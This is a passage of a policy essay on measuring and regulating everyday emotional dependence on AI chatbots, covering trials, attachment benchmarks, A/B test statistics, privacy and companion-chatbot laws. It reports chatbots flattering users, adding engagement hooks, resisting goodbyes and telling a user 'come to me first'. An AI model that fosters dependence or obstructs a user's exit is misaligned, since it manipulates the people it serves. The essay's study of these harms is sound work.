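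These results suggest that everyday, practical use can displace human contact, which a count of crises would not detect. But the evidence is not strong. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and the p-value for loneliness was 0.028. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may be the most dependent.

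A standard rule of thumb shows why small effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Long trials need to start with more people because many drop out. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) answered a second survey about a year later.

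| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | People needed per group at the end | People needed at the start if 37% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 17,300 |

At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, a two-week trial with 1,600 people in each group would cost about $210,000 in participant payments. That is a lot for a university team, but OpenAI could recruit 17,300 users in an afternoon.

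A company can still make a holdout look reassuring by ending it after three weeks, before skills have had time to fade, or by comparing each version only with the one before it. If ten successive updates each made users lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations, each test would need 40,000 people per group to detect the change. Comparing users who received all ten updates with a group kept on the original version would take only 400 people per group to detect the total change of 0.2. Nobody should have to go a year without safety fixes, so the company would withhold only changes to the chatbot's manner, memory and reminders.

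### Publishing the whole distribution

OpenAI's weekly figure for emotional attachment counts only users above a threshold. The company could also publish how many users fall into each band below that threshold, and how many days a week people in each band use ChatGPT.

To show how use changes over time, a company should publish how many people went from using the chatbot weekly to using it several times a day within three months. Many of these people will have found a good use for the chatbot, so the number would not by itself be evidence of harm, but it would help researchers decide what to investigate.

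A company could still manipulate results reported in bands. It could make the lowest band very wide, or change the questionnaire so often that nobody can compare one year with the next. Growth could also make the results look better. If a company with 100 million users has 10 million who are mildly dependent, and it gains 100 million casual users, the share falls from 10% to 5% even though 10 million people are still mildly dependent. The company should therefore publish the number of people as well as the percentage.

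### Testing how a model treats attachment

Researchers can test a model before release and without personal data. An early example, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), tested models with 368 single messages and found that replies encouraging companionship were much more common than replies setting boundaries. Newer benchmarks use longer conversations.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a Claude model play four people, including a student revising for an exam and a widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request and then, over up to 12 messages, treated the chatbot more and more like a person, a loved one or a replacement for friends. It tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026. AI judges scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

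The smaller of two Claude models had the lowest average, 0.14, and an older Grok model had the highest, 0.99. Another Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Models from the same company scored much more alike than models of similar size from different companies, which suggests that attachment depends largely on how a company trains its models.

The benchmark's results also depend heavily on the judge. Two AI judges ranked the eight models almost identically, but one gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while the other gave that score to only 9%. When Singh and colleagues tested whether pressure from the user made each model's replies worse, the judges disagreed in 10 of 24 comparisons, so a company could often get the result it wanted by choosing the judge.

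Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a less extreme approach in *EUDAIMONIA*, starting from messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. They rewrote about two-thirds of these to make bad replies more likely, then checked models' replies for nine faults. These included flattery, offering to replace human relationships, and "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. The table shows how often three models released in September 2026 failed these checks.

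| Model | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |

Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the test questions 19 months before Grok 4.7, so a company can improve quickly, though it might do so by training on the questions, which have been public since May 2026. Huang and colleagues therefore kept a set of longer conversations secret, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on those too. The researchers chose messages that older models had handled badly, so the percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in everyday use.

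*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) found worse results after putting ten recent models through 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. In its tests of emotional dependence, models showed the desired behaviour 63% of the time but avoided the undesired behaviour only 35% of the time. They invited the user to continue or come back in all but 1.7% of conversations (one out of 60). Some of those invitations may have been routine offers of further help, but a fault that appears in almost every conversation would affect ordinary users as much as vulnerable ones.

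The MIT Media Lab publishes these scores as an "AI Nutrition Label", and researchers, not the companies, run the tests. But different companies lead different benchmarks. Claude models did best in *CoMPASS*, and Claude Sonnet 5 was best at avoiding undesired behaviour in ImpactBench's dependence tests, while Grok 4.7 leads *EUDAIMONIA*. The tests cover different models and faults, so these results may all be right, and each company can advertise the result most favourable to it.

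None of these benchmarks focuses on how a chatbot responds when someone wants to leave. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that chatbots resisted their attempts to end a session, and one recalled having to tell a chatbot to "shut up". After every update, researchers could give general assistants the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues used on companion apps, and add cases where users say they are trying to cut down. A company might respond by training its model to say a polite goodbye but tempt the user to stay in the message before it, so judges should read the whole conversation.

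A chatbot could also pass such tests by being cold to everyone. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to avoid rewarding coldness by separating real support from a show of warmth. Models designed for role-play rank near the bottom, even though they are the most immersive. Tests of replies also don't cover notifications or reminders, which can bring people back even if the model handles goodbyes well.

### Two versions with the same crisis rate

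Suppose a company tests its current chatbot, version A, against a new version B. In a given week, 0.15% of each version's users show signs of a crisis. The weekly return rate is 70% with A and 72% with B, and the share of users who want to cut down their use is 20% with A and 23% with B.

Out of every 1,000 users, 20 more return with B, and 30 more want to use the chatbot less. Even if all 20 extra returning users want to cut down, at least 10 others must have started wanting to as well. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, 30 in every 1,000 is 36 million people.

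| Measure | Would it block version B? |
|---|---|
| Crisis count | No, the rates are equal |
| Average satisfaction | Probably not, since users may like each conversation |
| Weekly return | No, it favours B |
| Gap between actual and desired use | Yes |
| Regret days later | Yes, if people regret the extra visits |
| Holdout lasting months | Not before launch, but it could lead the company to withdraw B |
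| Count above a dependence threshold | No, if the change is below the threshold |
| Full distribution of dependence scores | Yes, if the company has set a limit for the middle bands |
| Model tests | Only if B's replies are the cause |

It is not always bad when more users want to cut down. If B had added a weekly summary of time spent, more people might have noticed a habit and begun to change it, and their use should then fall. Here, more people are coming back and more of them wish they used the chatbot less, which is a much clearer sign of dependence.

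The company needs to set a rule before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to decide that higher retention outweighs everything else. *Optimising for Flourishing* argues that a gain in one part of people's lives should not hide a serious loss in another, although nobody has yet tested its framework in practice. In this example, the company might agree not to launch any version that raises the share of users who want to cut down by more than one percentage point.

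The rule must also specify how to treat uncertain results. With 5,000 survey answers for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so B clearly exceeds the one-point limit. With 500 answers, it runs from about −2 to 8 points, so B may or may not exceed it. If the rule blocks a launch only when the survey clearly shows a breach, a company can launch B by running a small survey. A better rule would require the company to show that the increase is below one point.

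The company would need about 3,000 survey answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 23%. Detecting the rise in weekly return would take about 8,200 users per version, and detecting a 10% increase in the crisis rate, from 0.15% to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million. If a smaller test finds no difference in crisis rates, it may therefore have had too few users to detect one.

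### Privacy and who should hold the data

Answers about loneliness or loss of control are sensitive, especially when linked to a record of the person's chatbot conversations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that people were more willing to seek emotional support from a chatbot if they could delete conversations or remain anonymous than if they had more technical protections. Both options make dependence harder to study, because researchers can't analyze deleted conversations or follow an anonymous user for three months.

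Most of the proposed measures, however, don't require anyone to read conversations. A company could randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot and count their visits, while an outside research group sent the surveys and kept the answers. A code would link the two sets of data, and the company would see results only for large groups. Otherwise, the company could identify people who said they wanted to cut down and send them a discount just before they cancelled.

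The outside group would need the usage records as well as the survey answers. Two weeks after a trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it significantly less than the others. But the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no statistically significant difference in use. Some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, although the smaller sample could also explain the result.

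Users can supply some of these records themselves, as they did in *LLMs as Oracles* through a donation tool that analysed their chat histories and showed them the totals. Researchers can use donated records to check a company's figures. But people who volunteer their histories may differ from other users, and only the company can randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot.

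## Rules that would reach ordinary users

A company that measures unwanted use among its adult customers can keep the results private and leave its product unchanged. Legislators could require more, but the chatbot laws they have passed so far mostly concern suicide and children.

### Which users the existing laws protect

Congress has passed no law on chatbots, so American rules come from the states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion chatbots that existed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to refer users to help if they mention suicide or self-harm. Limits on manipulation and dependence generally protect only minors.

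The table compares some of these laws with a later one from New York and with rules in China and the European Union.

| Law | In force from | Duties towards adults | Extra duties towards minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Crisis protocol; notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis protocol; notice if users might think they are talking to a person | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Lawsuits by injured users; at least $1,000 per violation |
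| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Crisis protocol; notice every three hours | Hourly notice; ban on manipulative engagement | Lawsuits under consumer-protection law |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Crisis protocol; notice if users might think they are talking to a person | Break reminder every three hours; no feigned distress when the user wants to leave | Lawsuits by users |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | None | Ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features | Attorney general; a court may shut the chatbot down |
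| China's measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Crisis intervention; time reminder every two hours; ban on inducing dependence or obstructing exit | No virtual partners or relatives; time limits | Orders to correct or close the service; small fines |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | February 2025 | Ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

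SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. OpenAI must respond if an office worker who talks to ChatGPT every night mentions suicide, but it doesn't have to suggest a break if that person talks for five hours, because that duty applies only to users it knows are minors.

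According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding any user at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law has no such clause. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and JCOTS reports that industry representatives obtained substantial changes and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. But the changes it names are exemptions for smart speakers and video games, so we don't know whether companies also got this clause removed.

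Federal politics may also explain why adults get so little protection. In December 2025, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The order exempted child-safety protections, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for that reason.

States have since adopted more restrictions. New York's governor signed the ban on unsafe companion features on 28 October 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California passed a law in September requiring developers to assess their models' risks to children and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California's new child-protection laws also limit chatbot sessions.

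A Virginia bill, SB 796, came closer to addressing mild dependence in adults. It would have required any chatbot operator with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify people who were becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk. Penalties could have reached $50,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Legislators sent the bill for study instead of passing it.

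### China's rules on dependence and Europe's on manipulation

China's rules protect adults more than any American law does. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by a Tokyo law firm, sets out the duties:

- A company may not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.
- It may not make addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.
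- It must remind anyone who uses the service continuously to watch the time, every two hours.
- When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation.

These rules might still not cover the office worker. They exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and a company could describe a general chatbot as one of these. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the rules probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

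The fines are also trivial for a large company. Regulators can charge 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for a serious violation or a refusal to correct one. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health, so even under these rules a severe incident costs more. Regulators can also close a service, which is a much greater threat than the fines.

Severe incidents abroad helped bring about these rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China had no similarly publicised cases, but that its policy discussions often cited the Character.AI case. A Chinese standards body then listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk, and regulators drafted rules to address it. Publicity about a death can therefore lead to protection for users who are in no danger of severe harm, as well as for those who are.

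Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the first laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin argues that American law leaves the relationship with the chatbot to the user's judgement and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China regulates the relationship itself. Washington and Oregon have since narrowed this difference for children but not for adults.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers adults, but the technique must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Losing one evening to a chatbot would not qualify. The Act's introductory text mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a user would have a better argument after a year than after a week.

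The European Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. This could help users whose losses are too small for the AI Act to cover, but it would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states approved it.

### Reminders and disclosures

Several states require repeated notices telling adults that the chatbot is not human. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island and Washington, all with three-hour intervals. The notices may help someone who is confused about what they are talking to, but the office worker already knows it is a chatbot.

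Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent users from becoming attached to it. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe decades of research in which people behaved socially toward computers while insisting they knew they were dealing with a machine.

A reminder to take a break is better suited to mild dependence, but the evidence from online gambling is discouraging. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. A plain message led 0.67% of the gamblers who saw it to stop. A fuller message, which told them that few people play for so long, roughly doubled that share, but only to 1.39%.

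TikTok had a similar experience with a prompt that teenagers saw after an hour of use. NPR reported in 2024, citing court documents, that the company found daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. People who have already decided to cut down might respond more strongly to a reminder, but OpenAI has not published results for its own reminder.

The office worker talks for one hour at a time, so a two- or three-hour timer would never run out. A company could also restart the timer after a short pause. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's law doesn't say how long a pause must be to end a "continuing" interaction.

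JCOTS recommends showing users a summary of their use at the end of every session and on their account page, which would reach people who use a chatbot briefly each day. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people who saw such totals often said they would cut down, but the study did not show whether they did. A summary would take contented users only a moment to read. Repeated notices that the chatbot is not a person could be more unpleasant for someone who is lonely and knows it.

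### Bans on manipulative farewells

A ban on manipulative replies to goodbyes would stop chatbots from working against a user's decision to leave. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, such replies kept people talking longer without making them expect more enjoyment, so a ban would take away little that users value.

How much these bans cover depends on their wording. In Oregon, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), a chatbot may not produce a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to end a conversation. That would prohibit a plea to stay but probably not a cheerful hint that the companion has "one more thing" to say, which was the most effective tactic in the experiments. Washington's law, as summarised on Mondaq, has a longer, open-ended list of banned techniques, including feigning negative emotions when a minor tries to use the chatbot less or delete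 an account. China's rule is the broadest because it prohibits continuing a conversation in any way that obstructs a user's exit.

A company could comply with all of these rules and still tempt users to keep chatting before they say goodbye. Hiniker and colleagues found that general assistants often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do something more, such as suggest other ways to cook potatoes. JCOTS suggests turning these questions off by default and letting users turn them on. In the imaginary A/B test, this would have made the helpful version, which stopped asking questions late in the evening, the standard one regardless of its effect on retention.

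Any such rule needs an exception for safety. A user who says "goodbye" may be planning suicide, and a chatbot that had to close immediately could not ask what they meant. Some people would also lose jealous or needy fictional characters they enjoy, but if the ban covered only default settings, they could still choose such characters deliberately.

### Defaults that pause or end a session

A chatbot could close at a set hour unless the user chose otherwise. This would require less self-control than a reminder, because users would have to act to continue.

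Compulsory limits have a poor record in online games. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no overall fall in heavy gaming afterwards. The data did not identify which accounts belonged to minors, so children may have played less while adults played more. Children may also have borrowed adults' accounts.

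Limits that people set for themselves have done better. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment kept the limits they had chosen, and their use fell by 16%. A law could require chatbot companies to ask every new user, and existing users once a year, whether they want a closing time or a limit on how many days a week they can use the chatbot. If a user loosened a limit, the change would take effect the next day, when the temptation had passed.

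If a rule required chatbot companies to ask users whether they wanted a closing time, an office worker could block conversations after 10 p.m., while someone who likes talking at midnight could decline. A company might hide the question in a long set-up form or word it so that refusing seemed normal, so a regulator would have to specify how to ask it. Users could still easily switch to a rival's chatbot after 10 p.m., unless they could set one limit on their phone for all such apps. The block should also make an exception for anyone in crisis.

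### Limits on training for engagement

Hiniker and colleagues propose prohibiting companies from optimising for engagement. This would address the cause of the problem, since a model that isn't rewarded for holding people's attention is less likely to learn to do so. Chalkidis and Søgaard go further, proposing that developers train models to encourage users to disengage. They see no economic incentive for companies to do this, so they argue for regulation.

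A company could easily avoid a ban on training for longer conversations by training on users' approval instead, which brought more people back in Chai's experiments. China's rule has a similar gap, because a company can foster dependence without making it a goal.

A ban on all such signals would be harder to avoid, but it would also hurt users by making it harder for developers to tell which changes improve a chatbot.

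Regulators could instead allow these signals but prohibit any major release that raises unwanted use by more than a set amount. Colorado's law is a partial model. It requires "reasonable measures" against replies that simulate emotional dependence with minors. Under the attorney general's proposed rules, whether those measures are reasonable would depend partly on how well the company tested, monitored and corrected its product, Tobey and colleagues report. Extending this approach to adults would require giving inspectors access to A/B test results, which companies guard closely.

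### Audited publication of dependence

American transparency rules currently focus on crises. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Oregon and Washington also require companies to publish this number. A company could halve or double its number of mildly dependent users without changing anything in these reports.

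Chinese companies must tell regulators, in safety assessments, how many users they have, how old the users are and how long they use the service. These figures come closer to measuring dependence, but the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

A law could also require surveys of unwanted use, with an outside auditor choosing the sample. Publishing the results would give journalists and investors a number to compare between companies, and regulators evidence for stricter rules. Publication alone may achieve little, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 even though the scores it published with the model were lower for emotional reliance.

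### A duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Applied to chatbots, this duty would cover new tactics that a list of banned features would miss. A company that learned from private conversations when a user felt lonely could not use that knowledge to time its notifications.

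Nobody has shown that a legal duty to act in users' best interests would reduce dependence. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted a closely related proposal because directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the behaviour it would restrict. Judges would also have to decide what is in a user's best interests, and a company would argue that users who keep coming back are benefiting.

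A narrower duty would be easier to apply. If a user tells a chatbot that they want to use it less, the company would have to act on that wish and could not train or design the product to defeat it. The company might then avoid asking users what they want, so the duty would work best if companies also had to ask users about limits. The duty would not help people who haven't noticed that they have a problem.

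### A tax on attention

A tax could discourage overuse without a regulator having to judge each feature. In economic theory, the right tax on each extra unit of use equals the *marginal internality*, the part of that unit's future cost that the user ignores.

In the office worker's case, the internality was 3.6 units. A tax of that size reduces the evening's enjoyment from 10 units to 6.4. That is less than the 8.4 units of cost the worker does count, so the worker closes the app.

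The same tax can harm someone else. Suppose a neighbour with perfect self-control also gets 10 units of enjoyment from the evening but loses only 9 the next day. The evening is worth having without the tax. The tax reduces its value to 6.4, which is less than the 9 lost, so the neighbour gives it up. An ideal tax would be 3.6 for the first person and zero for the neighbour, but no tax office can tell which person is which.

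The estimates by Allcott and colleagues give a rough idea of the average internality for social media. In their figures, 48 minutes of overuse a day, or 16.8 hours over three weeks, cost each person $4.62. If demand follows a straight line, the loss is half the internality per hour times the hours of overuse:

$4.62 = ½ × internality × 16.8, so internality ≈ $0.55 an hour

If chatbots were similar, the office worker would pay about $16.50 a month for an hour each night.

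An extra hour of chatbot use currently costs the user nothing. To charge for it, a government would have to make companies meter and bill every user, including people who chose a free chatbot because they couldn't afford a paid one. Taxing the company's revenue is simpler, and the economist Paul Romer proposed such a tax on targeted advertising in 2019. But a revenue tax leaves the user's price at zero, so it can reduce overuse only by changing how the company designs its product.

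Suppose adverts one day earn 30 cents from an extra hour of conversation that costs 20 cents to provide. A 40% tax on advertising revenue would take 12 cents and turn a profit of 10 cents into a loss of 2 cents. The company would no longer want to prolong the session. But the tax would give it no new reason to shorten a subscriber's session, since subscriptions aren't advertising revenue. The company could also avoid the tax by replacing adverts with commissions on purchases.

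The tax would achieve very little today. ChatGPT's adverts bring in only $2 to $3 a year per free user. Even a tax that took all of that would be far below the roughly $200 a year that an hour of use each night would cost at 55 cents an hour. The tax might also make the service worse for free users.

### Objections to regulating ordinary use

The privacy association IAPP observes that the new chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Adults have good reason to resent a legislature that decides how much comfort they may get from a chatbot. This objection is strongest against compulsory time limits and taxes, which affect users who are happy with their habits as much as those who want to cut back. It is much weaker against a cutoff time that users choose, because such a rule helps people carry out their own decisions.

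Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States, because users could argue that a law making chatbots colder violates their right to receive a chatbot's words. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, and adults have stronger rights than children. Courts accept requirements to disclose plain facts more readily than bans on what someone may say. Requiring a summary of use or an optional closing time would therefore be legally safer than banning warmth or flattery.

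Rules that protect all users equally have an advantage over rules for children because companies don't need to find out users' ages. MultiState notes that some states apply restrictions to all users for this reason. Colorado and Georgia instead require companies to estimate ages.

Requiring companies to identify dependent adults creates a privacy problem. Under a law like SB 796, software would have to examine private conversations for signs of attachment. China also requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Companies can set closing times and offer simple exits without examining conversations or collecting these details.

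Compliance costs more per user for small firms. If surveys and an audit cost $500,000 a year, a company with 1.2 billion users would pay about 0.04 cents per user, while an app with 500,000 users would pay $1 each. That is a lot for a business like Chai, which earns less than $4 per user. Exempting small apps would protect new competitors but leave some people with intense attachments unprotected. A regulator could apply cheap rules, such as the one on exits, to every app and require audits only of large companies.

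People with few other sources of company may have the most to lose from rules on companion chatbots. When China's rules took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots, according to Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). The rules did not ban companions for adults, and they encourage companionship for older people. But a large company that earns little from such features may prefer removing them to risking a dispute about what counts as inducing dependence. Housebound users who benefited from a persona then lose it along with users who wanted to stop.

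Clearer duties would reduce that risk. A company can easily check whether its app closes when asked, but it can't be sure that none of its millions of users will become dependent. If the law punishes companies for users' dependence without specifying what precautions are enough, the cheapest way to comply is to withdraw the feature.
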